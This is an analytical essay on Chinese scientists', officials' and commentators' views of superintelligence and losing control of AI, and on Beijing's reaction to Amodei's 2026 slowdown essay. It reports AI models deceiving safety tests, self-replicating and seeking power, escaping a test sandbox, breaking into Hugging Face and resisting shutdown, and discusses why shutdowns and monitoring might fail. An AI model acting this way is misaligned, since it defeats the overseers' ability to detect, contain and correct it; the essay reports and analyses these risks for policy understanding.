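*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Chinese companies talk about it less than American ones do, and many Chinese researchers describe their goal in human terms. Qian compares that goal to building a human from the ground up, in contrast to Silicon Valley's superbrain made of code. This suggests that Chinese companies expect general AI but not superintelligence.

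This is roughly right as an account of how they talk, though Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, is at least a partial exception. Wu argues that training data limit an AI to what people have already expressed. He expects that an AI able to learn from the physical world and upgrade its own design would eventually surpass its training.

The observation is much weaker as an account of what companies expect. Chinese founders avoid large questions about the future for political and commercial reasons, so their silence on superintelligence reveals little. Recursive self-improvement also makes it hard to separate general AI from superintelligence. If an AI as good as a human researcher can build a better one, the argument gives no reason for the process to stop at human level. Anyone who, like Tang, treats self-improvement as a critical path to general AI needs a further reason to think it stops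 there.

Progress from general AI to superintelligence might be slow. Chips might run out, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Learning through robots would also be slow, because a robot needs time to physically practise a task such as lifting a patient. A company that believed this could expect general AI and still regard superintelligence as too distant to plan for. It would agree with Silicon Valley that superintelligence is possible but expect it to arrive later.

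Published Chinese timelines do little to settle this. One of the superintelligence forecasts cited in ifeng's article, three to four years, came from John Schulman of the American company Thinking Machines. A Chinese laboratory's rules for its own research agents would be more informative. If it already limits which parts of the next model those agents may change without a person's approval, it is taking the possibility seriously, whatever its founder says in public.

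## Warnings about losing control of AI

Chinese company founders say little in public about superintelligence, but some of the country's most senior scientists have warned for years that people could lose control of it. The warning has also appeared in regulators' guidance since 2024, and in 2026 it appeared in a speech by Xi and in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. The warning has had much less effect on the rules that companies must follow.

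### What the scientists fear

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). He thought the machines themselves or people misusing them could cause the destruction. A year later, according to MIRI, he said that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough. Deception would undermine most safety testing, because a model could pass the tests by behaving well only while being tested.

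Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. In an interview the next year, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On this view, AI could destroy humanity without being hostile to it, as a builder might destroy an anthill. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that scientists still had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

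At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots became about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", as Elmgren quotes him in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He was talking about neural networks, which he considers fragile and hard to explain or steer. At the time, he worried most about fraud using deepfakes.

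Zhang Bo also argues that machines that obey people completely cannot become intelligent, because intelligence requires "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". A laboratory robot that may only carry out listed steps, for instance, is easy to control but will never try an experiment its owners hadn't thought of. Yet he also wants people to restrict any machine that surpasses them. His positions imply giving machines more freedom as they improve and then taking it away, which only works if someone can tell when to do so.

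Huang Tiejun was optimistic at first. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he admitted that nobody knew whether people would meet angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of general AI. They traced these dangers to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness", apparently meaning machines that understand their situation and evade human control.

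Elmgren finds the paper confused. The team recommended evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs through repeated variation and selection, as a "feasible route" to giving AI human values. A paragraph later, they called this extremely difficult and said only a complete simulation of the human brain would work.

### A pause, stronger shields or equal progress

Zeng and Huang both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Huang has since put more weight on defence. In mid-2025 an interviewer asked him whether pushing for both capability and safety was contradictory. Huang replied that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp, a reference to the Chinese word for "contradiction", which combines the characters for spear and shield. In the same interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. Elmgren considers that implausible,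 since OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime.

Huang has given no sign of regretting his signature, and supporting a pause is compatible with his support for building defences if the pause provides time to build them. He has consistently expected general AI in about 2045, which would leave plenty of time even without a pause. Someone who expects it in three years has more reason to want one. Defences also help more against some dangers than others. Better cybersecurity can stop a criminal who uses AI to attack a bank, but it is less useful if the bank's own AI system is deceiving the bank.

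Zhou Bowen proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. The name comes from a graph of safety against capability, on which equal progress produces a line at 45 degrees. Suppose a laboratory's newest model gains 20 points in capability while its safety methods gain only 5. Under Zhou's rule, the laboratory should work harder on safety. If that isn't enough, it should hold back the next model until safety catches up, which, read literally, is a conditional pause.

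Progress in safety and capability is hard to compare because nobody has a scale on which a point of safety equals a point of capability, and safety tests count only the failures that testers find. Equal progress also preserves any gap that existed at the start. If safety is already 30 points behind, it stays 30 points behind along a perfect 45-degree line.

Zhou and his colleagues also sorted safety methods into three layers. Methods in the most basic layer train a model to behave roughly as people want, those in the second let people intervene in how it works, and those in the most advanced have the model examine its own actions and revise its understanding of human values. Elmgren thinks this classification mostly points to areas of research that could help, and notes that several entries, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are goals rather than finished methods. Zhou wants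 developers to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", with safety built in from the start. His laboratory's main example, SafeWork-R1, uses training steps that don't obviously differ from the usual ones.

If Zhang Bo is right that intelligence requires freedom, then safety, understood as obedience, must eventually fall behind capability, and Zhou's line cannot stay straight. Zhou could reply that a machine with good values can be both free and safe, and that his most advanced layer is meant to achieve this. Zhang Bo has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness, but he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". If he means roughly the same thing by both terms, he would see complete alignment as dangerous in itself.

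### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety, and some Chinese experts wanted one too. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024. The next month the Party's Central Committee set the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but a senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on "frontier safety technology".

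Several groups competed to become the national institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the association's current Chinese name, so its organizers had apparently chosen that name at least five months before the launch. The association's English name instead puts safety before development.

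The association debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. The government avoided choosing between the rivals by building a network of existing institutions. Tsinghua is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests.

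Unlike Britain's institute, the Chinese association did not test advanced models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it, although some of its members did. Those members tested mostly for outputs the government dislikes, but also for whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. By July 2025 the association had begun to play some role within China, convening a session at which Chinese companies updated their safety promises.

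### How the warning entered official texts

Officials had used the language of human control before the association existed. In 2021 an advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan, now one of the association's leading figures, published ethical norms that included keeping AI always under human control. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, said in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. More specific warnings followed:

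| Date | Text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | A scenario in which future AI obtains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control |
| February 2025 | National Emergency Response Plan | AI security incidents on a list of dangers to monitor, with earthquakes and infectious diseases |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | The possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" as a principle |
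| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Duties for developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | The first known reference by Xi to loss of control of AI specifically |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | A warning that AI is already starting to improve itself; a detailed framework for agents |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | A warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

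TC260, the CAC's standards committee, writes the Framework. For version 3.0 it also brought in research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Warnings about losing control of AI in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* became more immediate between 2024 and 2026. According to Reuters' paraphrase, the 2024 version said it "could not be ruled out" that future AI would seek power. An expert interpretation of the 2025 version, published on the CAC's website, referred to risks to human survival and a possible "AI breaking loose". The preface to version 3.0 (2026) said that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be watchful in case its speed and direction exceed their foresight and control. A page later, however, the framework called the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority".

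*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) interprets the emergency plan's listing of AI beside natural disasters as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That may be right, but the plan also lists network data security, so a listed risk need not involve mass casualties. In September 2025, TC260 followed the plan with a guide for companies, which covers ten types of incident, such as cyberattacks using AI and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. Companies are to prepare, monitor, respond and recover, the same four phases China uses for floods and epidemics.

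The guidelines on agents give developers more concrete tasks. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to detect and interrupt improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The CAC and its partner agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk, along with poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. Loss of control in this sense would include an agent that keeps placing orders after its owner cancels them, even if the agent is not seeking power.

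In July 2026 Xi asked four questions about AI that Xinhua called "questions of the times": how humans should get along with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee *anquan* (safety and security) when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit as divides widen. In the English text quoted by MIRI, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to use laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

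Much of this language was familiar from the 2021 norms and Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. But a public speech by Xi gives officials a reason to act on it. Within two months, TC260 had presented Framework 3.0 as part of the effort to answer his four questions.

### The *Qiushi* essay

The strongest official language appeared on 16 November 2026 in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), a *Qiushi* essay signed Qing Yuan. The writer stated that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

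According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the term 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. But the passage was not a mistake, since the *Qiushi* website republished the section containing it as a separate article eleven days later.

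Qing Yuan warns of a threat to survival in one sentence of a long essay on international cooperation, calling it "even more alarming" than faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay recommends red lines, better monitoring and emergency response, and room for industry to experiment, but does not call for slower development. It also urges countries to share tools for finding risks and tracing vulnerabilities.

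Qing Yuan wants countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust before discussing harder ones. This may be realistic given relations between China and the United States, but the danger Qing Yuan finds most alarming could then be among the last that governments address together.

### What officials mean by control

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, told DigiChina after Xi's speech that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She said an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech suggested that the word also has a wider meaning, that of preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

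These meanings lead to different demands. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to balance its grid:

- For political control, the agent must not produce forbidden content.
- For cybersecurity, no intruder may take it over.
- For technological independence, no foreign supplier may be able to cut it off.
- To preserve human judgement, engineers must still understand the grid well enough to reject the agent's advice.
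- To prevent a runaway system, the agent must not copy itself elsewhere or resist being switched off.

An AI agent could run on Chinese chips, keep out hackers and avoid every forbidden subject, and still hide a copy of itself on another server. Engineers could also become so dependent on an agent, even a perfectly obedient one, that they approve whatever it proposes.

In July, Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders worry about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. She saw one hint that they might in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. She also thought any restrictions on Chinese open models might have more to do with keeping know-how in China than with alignment.

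Her doubt is less convincing when applied to the officials and writers below Xi. TC260's scenario of AI that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power has nothing to do with censorship or imported chips. The November essay in *Qiushi*, published after her assessment, describes the alignment problem when it refers to goals at odds with human expectations. Xi's phrase, "always under human control", fits all five meanings. He may have chosen it because the CAC, the security services and the safety researchers can each find support in it for what they already want to do.

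Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, explained to DigiChina why Chinese decision-makers now pay more attention to the subject. When Chinese models lagged behind, they considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought it was enough to regulate how models were used. As Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to engage with the dangers, partly because a country that wants to lead internationally must show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

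The dates partly support this explanation. Xi's speech came after Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, but TC260 published its first loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, and scientists had raised the danger even earlier. China's progress in AI probably explains why the leadership took up the idea better than it explains the idea's origin.

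### Whether the state could pull the plug

Many people in China see losing control of AI as a remote danger. Some think language models are the wrong foundation for general AI, so they see little reason to plan for a runaway superintelligence built on them. Others think the state could handle one. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says Beijing might "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible" if an AI went rogue.

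The Chinese state does have unusual power to do this. It can order companies to shut down services, and its existing emergency system assigns responsibilities and moves resources quickly. It can also cut off the internet in a whole region, which many other governments cannot do. If an AI system were running in one known data centre and visibly behaving badly, Beijing might well stop it sooner than Washington could.

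But officials would first have to notice that they had lost control, and Yao expects intelligent models to deceive people. They would also have to find every copy of the AI. In TC260's scenario the AI replicates itself, and copies on servers abroad would keep running during a blackout in China. The *Qiushi* essay similarly describes AI risks in general as beyond any single country's ability to contain.

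Shutting down AI will also become riskier as AI Plus succeeds, because switching off the agents that run hospitals, ports and power grids could itself cause a disaster. Officials might hesitate for hours or days while trying to confirm that the threat was real.

Events in 2026 have made the danger harder to dismiss as science fiction. Reuters reports that in July escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sealed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The incidents show that today's models, including a Chinese one, can get past barriers meant to contain them, although people discovered both incidents and neither came close to threatening human survival.

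### Rules, promises and research

The main binding rule for Chinese AI models is still the 2023 regulation on generative AI, which requires a safety assessment before the launch of any model that could influence public opinion. The 31 risks in the 2025 recommended standard concern political and other content, discrimination, unfair business conduct, individual rights and reliability. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues conclude that China's measures mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. The Framework includes loss of control, but it is not binding.

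A developer can spend weeks preparing a model to refuse forbidden questions because it cannot launch the model otherwise, but no comparable requirement makes it test whether the model would copy itself to an outside server. After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that she expected more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter rules on what companies may release.

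Courts may add some pressure on companies. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that a recent Supreme People's Court opinion made liability for harm caused by generative AI software depend on whether the provider was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers must take more care the more autonomous a system is. A company that had ignored a system's known tendency to escape controls would presumably find it harder to deny fault. But lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late for the kind of event Yao describes.

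In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more signed an updated version in July 2025, under which companies should pay more attention to the misuse of AI in high-risk fields. This brought the number of Chinese companies that have signed either version to at least 22. The companies did not specify in the pledges what test result would stop a release.

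In a *frontier safety policy*, a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if a model crosses a specific threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model can copy itself without help, the company will keep it in an isolated system until outside experts approve the safeguards. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish such policies, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want China to require them too. They argue that the policies would suit the "prepare" and "monitor" phases of China's existing emergency system.

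The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published a template for such policies in July 2025. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that a model needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can halt its development or release. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. But the laboratory is a non-profit, and companies are free to ignore its lines.

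Little is known about what companies test in private. DeepSeek has reportedly examined whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. Outside testing is more visible. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 models that write code, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. Reuters notes that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

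Chinese research on AI safety has grown noticeably since about 2023. Scientists have published broad surveys of alignment methods and built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. A commenter on Elmgren's article searched CSET's map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese. Most of the topics the commenter listed were older ones, such as protecting models from manipulated inputs and explaining their outputs. The search was quick and counted clusters rather than papers, so it is weak evidence of the total amount of Chinese work. The result is consistent with Elmgren's impression that a few institutions, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do much of the research on dangerous capabilities.

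Calls for slower development are allowed in China but have not become policy. A commentary in the state newspaper China Daily argued in February 2026 that it was better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety, and that countries with advanced AI should prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. When Xi visited Washington in September, he repeated that AI must remain under human control. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

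## Whether American safety appeals are meant to hold China back

In September 2026, many Chinese commentators feared losing control of AI but also distrusted the people asking to slow it down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had just published an essay calling for both slower AI development and tighter restrictions on China.

### What Amodei asked for

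In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that recursive self-improvement had begun and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

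His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

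He wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He expected to gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

The American lead matters to the plan because Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, an American critique. Otherwise, he fears, Chinese projects would overtake them, run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend eight extra months on safety, or eighteen if China falls that far behind.

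Amodei therefore urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted action against chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Chinese developers depend on those data centres to train their most advanced models, so losing access would hurt them. Amodei said openly that he expected the measures to "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, as quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

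### Beijing's replies

Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the tabloid accused Amodei of really wanting to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Stan reports that the commerce ministry took Amodei's post as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony".

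Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated an executive's personal post as though it were White House policy. The White House opposed the executive. On the day Guo spoke, President Donald Trump described the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026).

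All of these replies attack Amodei's motives, but none says AI is harmless. The Global Times editorial even cites the danger as a reason to include China, arguing that shutting it out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

### The containment argument

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) has the fullest version of the argument that safety appeals are a way to contain China. With the comments in the newspaper's other articles that week, it runs as follows:

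1. Companies that are ahead favour safety rules that protect their lead.
2. The essay that asks for a slowdown also asks for restrictions on China.
3. The companies that want a slowdown are still expanding.
4. The appeals are therefore meant to keep America ahead.

The claim about rules is partly true. Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that audits and safety tests raise costs that established companies can absorb and newcomers can't. A $10 million audit would be trivial for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but would take a tenth of a $100 million company's revenue. Some Americans make the same complaint. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called Amodei's proposal regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry obtains for its own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic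 is winning it and objects to letting the industry police itself.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, as California and New York did when they applied their safety laws only to large developers. Expensive audits would burden a start-up in Texas as much as one in Hangzhou. The argument about costs is a good reason to suspect companies of self-interest, but not of trying to hold China back.

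Amodei says outright that he wants restrictions to slow China. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory, since Amodei also says that global pacing will require China's cooperation. Amodei's position is consistent if the American lead is meant to give companies time for safety work. But using the lead this way shrinks it, and Amodei also promised that it would grow significantly. He could have both only if the restrictions slowed China by more than the safety work slowed the United States, and Beijing would find that hard to distinguish from containment.

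Other American advocates of slowing down count the effect on China as a benefit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose stated concern is existential risk, says that slowing American companies would be useful partly because it would slow China too. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

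Global Times cites plenty of evidence that the companies are expanding. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power in deals including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It also planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares, at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership".

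Buying chips does not show that a company is racing, since it can use the same chips to serve customers, test models for safety or train a stronger one. Global Times also cites OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra as a sign of insincerity, but OpenAI released it before the essay appeared. Its better evidence is a Wall Street Journal report that, less than a week after the essay, Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Such a wait would slow the leading companies most, since they have the strongest models, but it was only a proposal.

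The essay openly supports restrictions meant to hold China back, and the companies have commercial reasons to favor them. That doesn't prove the safety warnings are a pretext, because people who sincerely fear both runaway AI and Chinese power would have written much the same essay.

Some Chinese experts go further and say that nearly everyone in the American debate has the same aim. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thinks that companies calling for a slowdown and officials opposing one both want to preserve American dominance. This theory is almost impossible to refute with evidence about American policy on the pace of AI, because it treats both slowing down and speeding up as containment. Ma did add a testable prediction, that "no company will actually slow down".

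The suspicion is also much older than Amodei's essay. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a 2024 commentary on translated Chinese texts, Arcesati and Creemers discuss two scholars, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who already saw leadership in AI as a tool of American hegemony. Arcesati notes that such views became more common in China after Washington began restricting chip exports. Many Chinese readers would therefore have distrusted an American appeal for safety even before reaching its passages on China.

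### Voices for cooperation

In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reports a warning from Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, that a winner-takes-all contest would make common rules harder to build and leave the major powers without basic safeguards. The article adds that naming a winner would not remove the risks both countries share. If an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and attacks banks, Chinese banks are exposed whichever country has the better models. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told Qi that no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

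Dong Ting of Tsinghua University explains more generally why safety talks fail. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) describes scientists who agree about shared dangers at conferences and then watch their countries go back to competing. Dong thinks this happens because countries now also compete to define the risk. Americans stress existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthiness, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance.

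Dong's article appeared in China Daily a year before the dispute, so it was not a reply to Amodei. It is unusual in treating China's own position as strategic. Dong does not rule out cooperation, and suggests that countries try different systems of rules and learn from one another instead of seeking a single treaty. That might work for hiring algorithms or chatbots, but it is less reassuring for a system that can copy itself across borders, because one country's failed experiment could harm everyone.

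### Risk, motives or terms

The people who suspect containment and those who favour cooperation overlap. Ma told Chen that China was promoting international cooperation to manage the risks of AI, and two days later Global Times quoted him dismissing the American slowdown as a way to pressure China. Xin wants common rules, but he also thinks that containing China is taking priority over safety in Washington. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics expert in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that people should take the long-term risks seriously, but also that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate AI's dangers, because danger makes them look like "strategic infrastructure" and raises their value.

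They differ somewhat about how close the danger is. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried American companies. He said Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. Xu may be right that Chinese laboratories have seen fewer alarming incidents, but speeding up to understand the risks would also bring them closer. Some laboratories have already seen signs of trouble. In a paper cited by Thorbecke and co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

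There is little disagreement about American motives, at least in what Chinese newspapers print. The main disagreements are about the terms of an agreement and whether bad motives are a reason to refuse to talk. Xin and Dong think governments can cooperate while distrusting each other. Those who stress containment answer that an agreement on American terms would leave China permanently behind. In the American proposal *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) accepts that China will not sign such an agreement. But he proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one, which Chinese critics could easily cite as more evidence of containment.

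Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, a serious incident at DeepSeek or Moonshot would influence Chinese policy more than further American appeals for a slowdown.

### American models as a threat to China

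On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a warning in the CAC's journal. He listed six major risks, and Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that threats to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" came first. Chen Yixin feared that hostile forces would use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a blog of translations from Chinese, explains the worry that cheap, convincing messages that seem human could weaken the Party's hold on power.

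Chen Yixin also cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He thought such models could make it faster to find software flaws and write programs that exploit them, which would endanger critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

The minister also made the containment charge, warning that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to justify technology controls, monopolize standards and build closed systems, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. If American models threaten Chinese power grids, a slowdown by American companies would make China safer, whatever their motives. But chip restrictions would then make China less safe, because they would leave it with less computing power for its own AI defences. A security official could therefore welcome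 the slowdown Amodei proposed for American companies and still reject everything he proposed for China.

### Chips and distillation

Chip controls are the oldest and strongest of the Chinese grievances. Supporters can defend them on safety grounds, since a laboratory with fewer chips will take longer to build a dangerous model. But hospitals, mines and factories need computing power too, and the controls make the AI Plus programme more expensive. Leicht and Singer say Beijing reacted to Amodei as it did partly because it fiercely opposes any American attempt to contain China's economic development.

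*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer might put a million programming questions to Claude and train its own model to imitate the replies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI restrict it in their terms of use. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

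Restrictions on distillation could serve safety or profit. A distilled copy may acquire a model's hacking skills without its safeguards, which is dangerous, but it may also do the same work for a fraction of the price. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thinks Amodei wants to limit Chinese access to American models to protect Anthropic from cheaper open ones. She has a point about the competition, since Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in a spring 2026 count, more than American ones. If Anthropic's main worry were missing safeguards, it could offer to help Chinese developers add them, at little commercial cost.

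### A Chinese venue and a joint promise

China has also been building institutions where it would help write the rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi unveiled it at the city's AI conference a year later. The idea resembles an earlier proposal by Huang and Yao for China to counter a technology alliance of democracies by creating regional bodies to share data, technology and infrastructure with other countries.

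Governments that can't afford to build their own models may find this offer more attractive than Amodei's, in which democracies agree among themselves first and approach other countries later. But the Chinese argument that leaders in AI write safety rules that protect their lead applies to China too. By that reasoning, China has a reason to favour rules that suit open models, because it is the leading supplier of them.

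The White House said that Xi and Trump agreed at their September summit to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Thorbecke doubts that their new channel for reporting incidents will do much, because it is used only after something has gone wrong. She recalls that during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line.

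At their third summit of the year, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. But Washington had tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the meeting, and Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global AI regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

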